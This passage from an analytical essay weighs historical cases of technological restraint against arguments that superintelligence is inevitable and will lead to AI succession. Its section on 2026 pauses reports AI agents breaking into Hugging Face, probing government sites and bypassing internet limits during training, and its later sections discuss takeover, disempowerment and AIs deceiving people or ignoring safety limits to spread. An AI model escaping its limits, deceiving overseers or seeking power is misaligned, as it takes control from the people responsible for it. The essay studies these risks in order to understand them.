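American intelligence analysts disagreed with Kennedy at the time, although people often cite this gap as proof that experts wrongly thought proliferation inevitable. In a secret estimate of June 1963, which the Wilson Center has published, the analysts concluded that there would be no widespread proliferation over the next ten years. In 1964 they gave India a better than even chance of building a bomb, and India tested one in 1974. They also judged, mistakenly, that Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided to build one, as Burr notes in *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* (2012). Their forecasts were much closer than Kennedy's. They had examined the programmes of individual countries, while he had argued in 1960 from inventions that made the bomb easier to build.

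States have undertaken or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, according to the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Sweden, for example, had the scientists and the uranium, and its military leaders wanted a bomb to deter a Soviet invasion. But the bomb was expensive, part of the governing party opposed it, and many Swedes assumed that the Americans would defend them anyway. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990.

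Most of the states that could have built nuclear weapons did not, but nobody prevented the weapons from existing. Physicists discovered fission at the end of 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. The following year, the American government proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have run all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) treats those years as a brief window in which great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. It also cites a lesson from Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals won't regard a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. An AI agreement that froze America's advantage in chips would invite the same complaint.

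This restraint may not continue. DW reports that researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute see more governments relying on nuclear weapons for defence. One researcher cites drastic changes in the nuclear policies of Finland and Sweden since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Both countries used to support disarmament, though neither is building a bomb.

Biological weapons are a less encouraging example. The United States had made them since the Second World War, but President Nixon renounced them in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons were slow and unpredictable. The country already had nuclear weapons, and a cheap way to kill on a large scale would mainly have helped poorer states. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of these weapons, took effect in 1975.

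The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then secretly expanded its own programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted the truth in 1992. The convention provided for no inspectors, and a factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who defected to the United States, later said that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement that the United States would give up biological weapons, and thought the Americans were hiding their own programme better. American restraint was real, but the United States had no means of proving it and did not persuade the Soviet Union.

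### Cloned and edited children

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many people assumed that a human clone would soon follow, and some doctors promised one. Dozens of countries then banned human reproductive cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. The United States still has no federal law banning it outright. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby but offered no evidence, and nobody has documented a human clone.

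The absence of human cloning probably reflects both refusal and a lack of demand. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and few people would put a woman and a child through that to get a genetic copy of somebody. Infertile couples can usually turn to in vitro fertilisation or a donor. But Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so the technical obstacle has shrunk, and still no rich eccentric or ambitious clinic is known to have cloned a person. Grace thinks human cloning and genetic manipulation would make a country more competitive, and she finds it notable that countries have mostly avoided both without any explicit agreement.

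Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's genes in a way the child can pass on. The tool that made it practical, CRISPR, dates from 2012. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. More than 70 countries prohibit the practice.

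He Jiankui's experiment shows that one person can break a norm that nearly everyone in his profession accepts. But nobody is known to have followed him, so his breach did not start a race. The parents could have avoided passing on HIV by other means, and most couples who carry a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. The temptation to edit embryos would be much greater if editing could reliably raise intelligence, which it can't yet do. Commercial interest is growing. In 2025 the American company Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether editing embryos could be made safe.

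### Supersonic airliners and mirror bacteria

Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from the 1970s until 2003, so humanity did not refuse supersonic flight. Britain and France built it, and only their national airlines flew it regularly. The Soviet equivalent carried passengers for less than a year. The American government paid Boeing to design a larger supersonic airliner, but Congress cut off the money in 1971 after a campaign against its noise, pollution and cost. Two years later the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom.

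Supersonic passenger flight failed mostly for commercial reasons, but the US ban on supersonic flight over land contributed to the failure. Airlines that could not fly at supersonic speed from New York to Los Angeles had a much smaller market across which to spread their costs. When a law makes a technology unprofitable, observers may see only the losses and conclude that nobody wanted it. President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban in June 2025, so this refusal may prove to be a delay of about half a century.

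Most molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which does not exist, would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala and colleagues, 2024) that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, and that its natural enemies might be unable to eat or infect it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought that nobody could build one for at least a decade, and recommended that nobody try. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal.

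Mirror life is the closest of the six cases to what opponents of superintelligence want, because the scientists stopped well before anyone could succeed and because a disaster would also harm whoever made the organism. But the scientists gave up fairly little, since chemists can produce mirror-image molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs, without a living mirror organism. The restraint is also less than two years old, so nobody has yet had to refrain from using a working method.

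| Technology | Who could have built it | What they stood to gain | What stopped them | How long it has held, and who broke ranks | What kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Perhaps 30 or more states | Security and prestige | Protection and pressure from allies, cost, a treaty | Since the 1960s for most; Israel, India and Pakistan stayed outside the treaty and North Korea left it | Refusal by most, after others had built it |
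| Biological weapons | Any state with a modern drug industry | A cheap way to kill on a large scale | Doubts about their use, nuclear weapons, a treaty | Since 1969 in the United States; the Soviet Union cheated for about two decades | Refusal by some, pretence by others |
| Human cloning | Probably a few specialised laboratories | Genetic copies for a small number of clients | Danger to the child, disgust, law | Since 1997; no proven breach | Refusal, with little demand |
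| Heritable genome editing | Skilled laboratories in many countries | Children without some diseases, perhaps one day enhanced children | Danger to the child, law, professional censure | Since 2012; He Jiankui in 2018 | Refusal, perhaps delay |
| Supersonic airliners | The United States, Britain, France, the Soviet Union | Several hours saved on a long flight | Noise, cost, the American ban over land | No airliner since 2003; Britain, France and the Soviet Union had gone ahead | Commercial failure, with a partial refusal |
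| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Knowledge, perhaps cheaper drugs | A warning from scientists, some of whom had wanted to build them | Since December 2024; no known breach | Refusal in advance |

Of these technologies, only human clones and mirror bacteria have never existed, as far as anyone knows. This matters for the claim that AGI will exist, because a single builder would make it true. If AGI spread as nuclear weapons have, with nine countries owning it and dozens abstaining, the abstaining countries would affect who controlled AGI but not whether it existed.

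### How researchers find technologies that nobody built

Six hand-picked cases can't show how common restraint is. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of concerns about harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes three cases that the group has investigated. The group estimates that geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It also estimates that forgoing trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine led to losses of $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million deaths in the Covid-19 pandemic alone. The third case is nuclear power, worth perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the countries that turned it down.

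If these estimates are even roughly right, people do pass up very large gains. AI Impacts attributes the lack of vaccine trials to "asymmetric justice", meaning that an ethics board is blamed if a volunteer dies but not if thousands die while waiting for a vaccine. But the gains from geoengineering would go to the whole world, and a country that paid for it would keep only a share. Neglecting a shared gain is less surprising than giving up an advantage over rivals. About thirty countries run nuclear reactors and China is building many more, so Borretti overstates the case in calling nuclear power effectively illegal everywhere. AI Impacts says only that some countries resisted it.

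The project's definition fits superintelligence awkwardly because it covers only concerns about harm that would not directly affect the person who gives the technology up. Someone who believed that superintelligence would kill its makers could refuse to build it out of self-interest. Grace herself notes that a machine that would ruin its owner is no more tempting than one that sprays filth in his face, which nobody needs a treaty to prevent. But the people with the money and chips to build superintelligence may not believe that it would ruin them.

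AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature. This is a sensible way to learn why restraint happens, but it is poor evidence of how often, since people who look for refusals will find them. The list includes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans only as plausible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated. Grace likewise presents her own longer list as a guess.

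Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more work. One is "death dust", radioactive material that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned as a weapon. Another is a 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which the physicist Edward Teller planned but nobody built. Maas argues that the list is probably too short because abandoned plans are less well remembered than weapons that were built, and may leave little or no record. If a government gives up a promising project out of caution, historians may also assume that the project would never have worked.

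Some cases may also be wrongly counted as refusals. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after 1900 partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine. But batteries were heavy and petrol was cheap, so drivers who wanted to travel far had a good reason to choose petrol. If many of the 160 cases have similar explanations, the list is too long. Even an accurate list wouldn't show how often people refuse valuable technologies, because nobody knows how many they could have built. If the total was 320, then 160 refusals would be half of it, but if it was 16,000, they would be 1 per cent. The lists refute the claim that people always build whatever pays, but we can't use them to estimate how likely people are to refuse the next technology.

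### Does restraint depend on having a substitute?

Barnett and colleagues reply to nearly all of this in the Mechanize essay. They accept that people can restrain a technology when something else does the same job about as well and nearly as cheaply. For example, a country without nuclear power can burn coal or gas. They think the true test is a technology with no substitute, and that attempts to prevent such a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They concede that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but say it would take many decades to give a country any competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

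The six cases fit this claim fairly well, which may be unwelcome to critics of inevitability. Cloning, edited embryos, supersonic airliners and mirror bacteria all had alternatives that satisfied most of the demand. The United States gave up biological weapons when it had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but pursued biological ones anyway, so a substitute doesn't guarantee restraint, though Barnett and colleagues never claimed that it did.

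Nuclear weapons, which they chose as the test, support their argument less well. If these weapons are irreplaceable and states can't resist irreplaceable weapons, it is hard to explain why most of the governments that considered them stopped. A defender could say that an American promise of protection was a substitute for having a bomb, which is plausible for West Germany and Japan. But then governments can use diplomacy to create a substitute where none existed. Countries without superintelligence might similarly accept a share in its benefits or a guarantee against attack, though a guarantee would be worth little if the guarantor could not control the superintelligence.

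Their other examples are of failed attempts to stop copying. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers but did not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet. In each case the technology already existed, and a few leaks were enough to defeat the restrictions. So these examples, like the rapid spread of AI models, are better evidence that an existing superintelligence would be hard to contain than that the first one would be hard to prevent.

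Drago argues that people can deliberately develop substitutes for a technology. Solar and wind power used to cost far more than coal, and governments and investors paid for them until they could compete. He wants similar support for AI that helps workers and for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If narrow systems did most of the valuable work, people would be less tempted to build general ones, though some temptation would remain if a general system could also win wars.

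Researchers could answer his objection that Mechanize judges what is decisive only after the fact by measuring the advantage before anyone knows the outcome. They would pick a goal, find the cheapest way to achieve it without the new technology, and divide that cost by the cost of achieving it with the technology. They would also record how long the advantage would take to arrive. Both figures should come from documents of the time, such as budgets and war plans, and the people who compile them should not know whether anyone went on to build the technology. If Barnett and colleagues are right, refusals should fail sooner where the ratio is high and the wait is short.

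In 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that it would have taken about 220 bombers with conventional bombs to do the damage that one aircraft did with an atomic bomb at Hiroshima. The advantage was also immediate. By this standard the bomb was decisive, and the claim that somebody would build it looks sound, but the claim that every capable state would build it fails. The result also depends on the goal. Nothing else matched the bomb for destroying a city, but a friendly superpower might be enough to deter an invasion of Sweden.

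AI would probably score high on such a measure, because machines that could do most intellectual work would quickly be useful for almost any goal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues for a worldwide halt, concedes that the historical parallels often involve technologies with modest short-term benefits, while AI is likely to be extremely useful before the point at which progress must stop. Maas makes a similar concession. Restraint has been easier where a technology took a long time to develop and brought in no money during development, where one institution controlled it, or where the public detested it. AI earns money at every stage, and several companies are developing it at once. The historical cases include no clear example of the whole world giving up something so immediately useful. That is a reason to doubt that a refusal would last, but it isn't evidence that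 one is impossible, because few people have ever seriously tried to bring one about.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have recently stopped some of their own work. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

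In September an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that the company would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government sites. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

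So a company in the middle of a race can stop training its best models within days, despite commercial pressure. But these pauses set a company back much less than a lasting refusal would. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that the length of task that AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If rivals kept up that pace while one company stood still, they would gain about 8 per cent on it in two weeks, a factor of eight in a year and a factor of 64 in two years. A company may well accept the 8 per cent loss to avoid another break-in, but not the much larger loss from a lasting refusal.

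OpenAI's rivals did continue with their own models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra also limited the model's deployment but not its existence, since OpenAI had already built it. The decision therefore does not address the worry that a dangerous AI will exist at all.

Earlier in the year, a change to Anthropic's own policy had shown the limits of such restraint. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this promise in February. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The race model would predict this change, since a leader in that model can be careful only in proportion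 to its lead. The change is also understandable, because a careful company that falls far behind may have no influence on the others. But a promise to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to, and Anthropic withdrew its promise for those circumstances. When it paused some of its work in the summer, the pause lasted weeks and Anthropic chose which work to pause.

### Why a pause is hard to prolong

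Pausing AI development is an easy decision for a company because it keeps its staff, chips and models and can restart quickly. For the same reason, a new chief executive, a shortage of money or a rumour about a rival could end the pause. Promises between rivals can also fail when neither side can check on the other. The Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system for verifying compliance.

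In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Barnett of Mechanize) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers a plan to gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor, and to ban training above a certain amount of computation. The plan could work now because few factories make the chips and most of the computing power is in large data centres. He lists 15 ways it could stop working, five of which he considers almost impossible to reverse.

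One of the five is progress in algorithms. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a dangerous model needed 100,000 chips today, in five years it would need about 400 at the slowest of those rates, and only one at a factor of 10 a year. A pause on large training runs would slow this progress, since researchers use such runs to test their ideas, but would not stop it. Barnett therefore thinks that governments would also have to restrict some AI research if they wanted a pause to last more than a few months. Proving that nobody is working on a better algorithm is harder than counting chips. He suggests regular interviews with researchers, and points out that few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret project.

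The other difficulty is that building a model is much harder to undo than a pause. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models (the numbers that make up a trained model) take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that said it had deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained. Barnett concludes that it would be far cheaper to avoid training such a model than to contain it. The scientists who gave up mirror bacteria did so at least a decade before anyone could have made them, whereas OpenAI stopped only after the agents that alarmed it had broken into other people's computers.

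## Would superintelligent AI lead to post-human life?

If restraint fails and someone builds a superintelligence, people might keep it under control, live beside it, or lose control of the future to it. Richard Sutton expects them to lose control and welcomes the prospect. His argument is good to examine because it is short and its premises are explicit.

### Sutton's four steps

Sutton set out the argument in his September 2025 interview with Patel. Its premises are:

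1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, "the most intelligent things around would gain resources and power".

He concluded that there will be a succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans". He called the four premises "clear and sure to happen", and Patel agreed with all of them.

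Sutton's conclusion would be true if machines exterminated humanity, but also if people with brain implants gradually came to run most companies and governments, a change with no clear starting point. *A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) describes today's humans as already mildly augmented by technology and traces the escape of intelligence from biology back to the first toolmakers, about 2.5 million years ago. To test Sutton's claim, someone would have to decide how much augmentation turns a human into a successor.

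The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premise about power. A being can gain resources and power without gaining control, as rich people often do in countries they don't rule. The argument works only if superintelligent beings gain so much that humans can no longer overrule them.

If someone is 90 per cent sure of each of the four premises, and the premises are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent, which is well short of making the conclusion inevitable. But the premises are probably not independent. Nobody can build a superintelligence without getting past the human level, so if "working out" intelligence just means being able to build it, the premise about superintelligence already includes the one about research succeeding. Counting those two as one premise raises the figure to 0.9^3, or about 73 per cent.

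Dependence between the premises can also lower the figure. Rapid success in AI research might frighten governments into uniting, so that humanity stayed divided mainly in futures where the research had failed. If each premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true can be as low as 60 per cent, if no two are ever false together, or as high as 90 per cent, if they are only ever false together.

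These figures also leave out other routes to succession. For example, if a united world government decided to hand power to AI, Sutton's conclusion would be true even though his premise about a divided humanity was false.

### Does a divided world have to let it happen?

Sutton begins by pointing out that there is no world authority, because such an authority could forbid superintelligence. Bostrom calls this kind of authority a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A democratic world government, a global dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine without rivals would be a singleton. Bostrom suspects that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one.

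If he is right, humanity's division is temporary. But to prevent the succession, humanity would have to unite before superintelligence arrived. Otherwise the superintelligence might succeed humanity and unite the world as the singleton.

However, humanity doesn't need a singleton to refuse one technology. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although these countries agree on little else. That agreement was much easier than one on AI would be, because industry found substitutes for the chemicals. But the states that control the supply of advanced chips could still agree to ban superintelligence while disagreeing about trade, religion and democracy.

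Sutton's premise is true but too weak to support his conclusion. He needs the stronger claim that no sufficient group of states will agree on this one subject and keep to the agreement. Because he sets no date, a ban that collapsed after eighty years would not prove him wrong.

### Would progress continue past the human level?

Sutton's confidence that researchers will figure out how intelligence works doesn't depend on the recent success of language models. He told Patel that these models imitate people and have no goals in the world, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He also expects people to understand the intelligence they design, but engineers don't understand how today's models arrive at most of their answers. If engineers built a superintelligence without understanding how it worked, it would be harder to control, and succession would become more likely.

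Superintelligence could arrive slowly, over decades or centuries, or quickly, through an intelligence explosion in which machines keep improving themselves. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against an intelligence explosion. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

Good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research also has bottlenecks. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. Chips and power stations take time and money to build. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, computing power has had to grow exponentially to produce linear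 improvements in performance.

Bostrom acknowledged in 2009 that the easiest improvements come first. He concluded that a singularity is possible only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of each improvement. To illustrate, suppose every doubling of AI's ability doubles the speed of AI research, and each doubling requires k times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes k/2 years, the third takes (k/2)^2 years, and so on.

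| Growth in difficulty (k) | First doubling | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 year | 9 months | 4 months | 3.8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 3 | 1 year | 18 months | 5 years | 113 years |

Ten doublings would make AI about a thousand times as able, assuming ability can be measured on such a scale. If k is below 2, each doubling takes less time than the last. At k = 1.5, the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into four years, which is impossible, so physical limits would have to stop the process at some point. If k is above 2, the doublings slow down, but at k = 3 AI would still become a thousand times as able in a little over a century.

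Thorstad's objections are therefore much stronger against an intelligence explosion than against Sutton's claim, which is only that people will eventually reach superintelligence. The objections would refute that claim only if improving AI became so much harder just above the human level that researchers gave up or ran out of money.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the pace was 1.9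 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but cannot explain why it has lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

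These numbers are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times for the estimated acceleration, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the estimate drops to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani), METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic's earlier progress might look slower than it was.

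Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they should need to.

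In informal polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the estimate were accurate, it would support Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, since the company's progress had only doubled. Progress would double if AI did about 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and made no difference to the rest. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

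Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra is a colleague of the METR researchers, but she did not work on their assessment and presents the view as her own. Her conclusion depends on whether the acceleration compounds. A single rise in pace could be the start of an explosion, or a one-off gain from better tools that is later offset as research gets harder. A second and third rise from the same cause would be much stronger evidence of compounding.

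For now, AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* in June that full recursive self-improvement had not happened and was not inevitable. On 30 November, Amodei said that models might soon be able to build their successors without human help. He announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, although he recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

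Such a rule limits how many generations of AI can be built in a year, however fast the machines work, though Anthropic's rule applies only to Anthropic. If each model has to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, at most 26 generations can be built in a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days allows only four to six.

### Does intelligence bring power?

Among humans, intelligence and power often belong to different people. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed the letter that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, but the US Army refused him clearance to work on it, and he had no say in its use. Sutton could reply that the differences in intelligence between people are small. Humans dominate chimpanzees, which are stronger, and a superintelligence might be as far above us in intelligence as we are above chimpanzees.

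But chimpanzees never owned anything that humans needed. People will start out owning the chips, factories and power stations that a superintelligence depends on, and at first they will have courts and armies to protect their ownership. Intelligence would give machines power only if they could take these things or people handed them over.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to make people hand control to AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection happens wherever things vary, pass on their features, and differ in how well they spread, even outside biology. AI systems meet these conditions because they differ from one another, developers base new versions on old ones, and customers adopt the versions that work best. He expects companies and armies that let AI act without waiting for human approval to tend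 to beat those that don't. Over time, he expects the most successful systems to be those that replace people, deceive them when it is useful, and gain power. He calls such traits selfish because they help an AI spread at the expense of others, whether or not it wants anything.

Even a small advantage can have a large effect. If 1 per cent of AI systems ignored some safety limit, and this let them spread 5 per cent faster than the rest in each round of copying, they would be in the majority after 95 rounds. But people can change which traits selection favours by changing the conditions in which AI systems spread. If a regulator imposed a penalty that cut the spread of these systems by 6 per cent a round, their share would shrink instead.

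Selection also turned wolves into dogs, which are friendlier because people chose which animals could breed. Similarly, AI systems will have to please people as long as people are the buyers. Hendrycks could answer that a system can please its buyers by deceiving them, and that human tastes will matter less once AI systems do most of the buying. Sutton's view of the future does not fit easily with this argument from selection, because he expects design to replace replication as AIs design other AIs. Careful designers could leave out traits that selection would have favoured. But if designers compete, their customers will still select among the designs.

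*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any rebellion by machines. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A government that is funded by taxes on AI companies and polices its streets with machines has less reason to listen to its citizens. People without wages also have less money to influence politics, so their economic and political losses reinforce each other. If AI produces most of the culture people consume, it may also weaken their wish to object. Each step could seem sensible to whoever took it, even if the result was irreversible.

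This is a better argument than Sutton's appeal to intelligence, because it requires only that AI be cheaper and more useful than people. Oil-rich states offer a partial test. Governments funded by oil often don't need to tax their citizens much, and many of them are undemocratic. Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, remained a democracy. This suggests that such institutions can survive when a government has another source of money, though Norway still needed its people to work.

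Jedlička objected in August 2026 that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs or their independence usually resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI when they went on strike in 2023. Jedlička points out that the workers AI displaces are often highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. He also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union, for example, may soften the effects of job losses more than the United States does, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

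Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues leave out too much opposition, but opposition can fail. He concedes that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and that a revolt can strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI will remove this need, so resistance would have to succeed while people were still hard to replace. Jedlička's critique is a reason to think gradual disempowerment less likely, but mainly in countries where people object early.

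### Bostrom's four futures

Over tens of thousands of years, the outcome may depend less on any one strike, law or company. Bostrom divides humanity's possible long-term futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and posthumanity. In a recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. On a plateau, it stays permanently near the present level or somewhat above it. Bostrom thinks neither of these two patterns is likely to last.

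He argues that an endless cycle of collapse and recovery would need a finely balanced cause, strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that had learned from earlier failures, but never strong enough to kill everyone. If each cycle carries some chance of extinction or of reaching posthumanity, the pattern will almost certainly end, unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough.

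A plateau short of a posthuman condition also needs an explanation. Bostrom sees no law of nature that rules out such a condition. If people could divide the task into achievable steps, difficulty alone would only delay it, and a barrier in one field would not prevent it, because biotechnology, AI and other technologies offer separate routes. The remaining explanation is a decision to stop, which would have to apply in every country and last for tens of thousands of years. Enforcing it might require worldwide surveillance or control over people's motives, and Bostrom suspects that a society with such powers might already count as posthuman. He still thinks a plateau could last longer than a cycle of collapses, since a very stable political system might preserve itself.

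This argument depends mainly on the length of time involved. If there is a 1 per cent chance in each century of leaving the human condition, the chance of still being in it after 100,000 years is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. But people might leave it by dying out. If extinction were three times as likely as posthumanity in every century, the chance of ever reaching posthumanity would be about 25 per cent. Bostrom's reasoning makes it likely that the human condition will end, but doesn't show whether it will end through extinction or posthumanity.

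Bostrom's definition of "posthuman" is also much broader than the replacement of humans by other beings. For example, a society qualifies if it has more than a trillion people or a life expectancy of more than 500 years. People with ordinary minds and human children could meet the life expectancy condition through better medicine. So even if posthumanity in this sense is nearly certain in the very long run, we would need a further argument to conclude that machines will take over. A civilisation could also refuse superintelligence for ever and still become posthuman another way.

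### Dick's argument and the silent sky

Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, proposes in *Cultural Evolution, the Postbiological Universe and SETI* (2003) that the improvement of knowledge and intelligence is the main force driving cultural evolution, so a society that can increase its intelligence will do so. Because machines can improve faster than biological brains, a civilisation that lasts long enough should become postbiological, with machines doing most of its thinking. Since many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, Dick thinks most alien civilisations, if there are any, may have already made this transition.

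His principle assumes that no society would ever decide it was intelligent enough, and our own civilisation, the only one we can examine, has not yet become postbiological. Such a transition also would not have to eliminate biological life. Veitas and Weinbaum expect a gradual change in which living bodies remain but technology shapes them more than natural evolution does.

Nobody has yet observed an alien civilisation. This may count against Dick, because machines that can survive in space for millions of years ought to spread and become visible, but how strongly it does so depends on how many civilisations there have been. If a thousand had reached our level within range of our telescopes, and each had an independent chance p of becoming a visible machine civilisation, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^1000, which is below 5 per cent if p is more than about 0.3 per cent. But if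 there have been no other civilisations, we can learn nothing about p from failing to see them.

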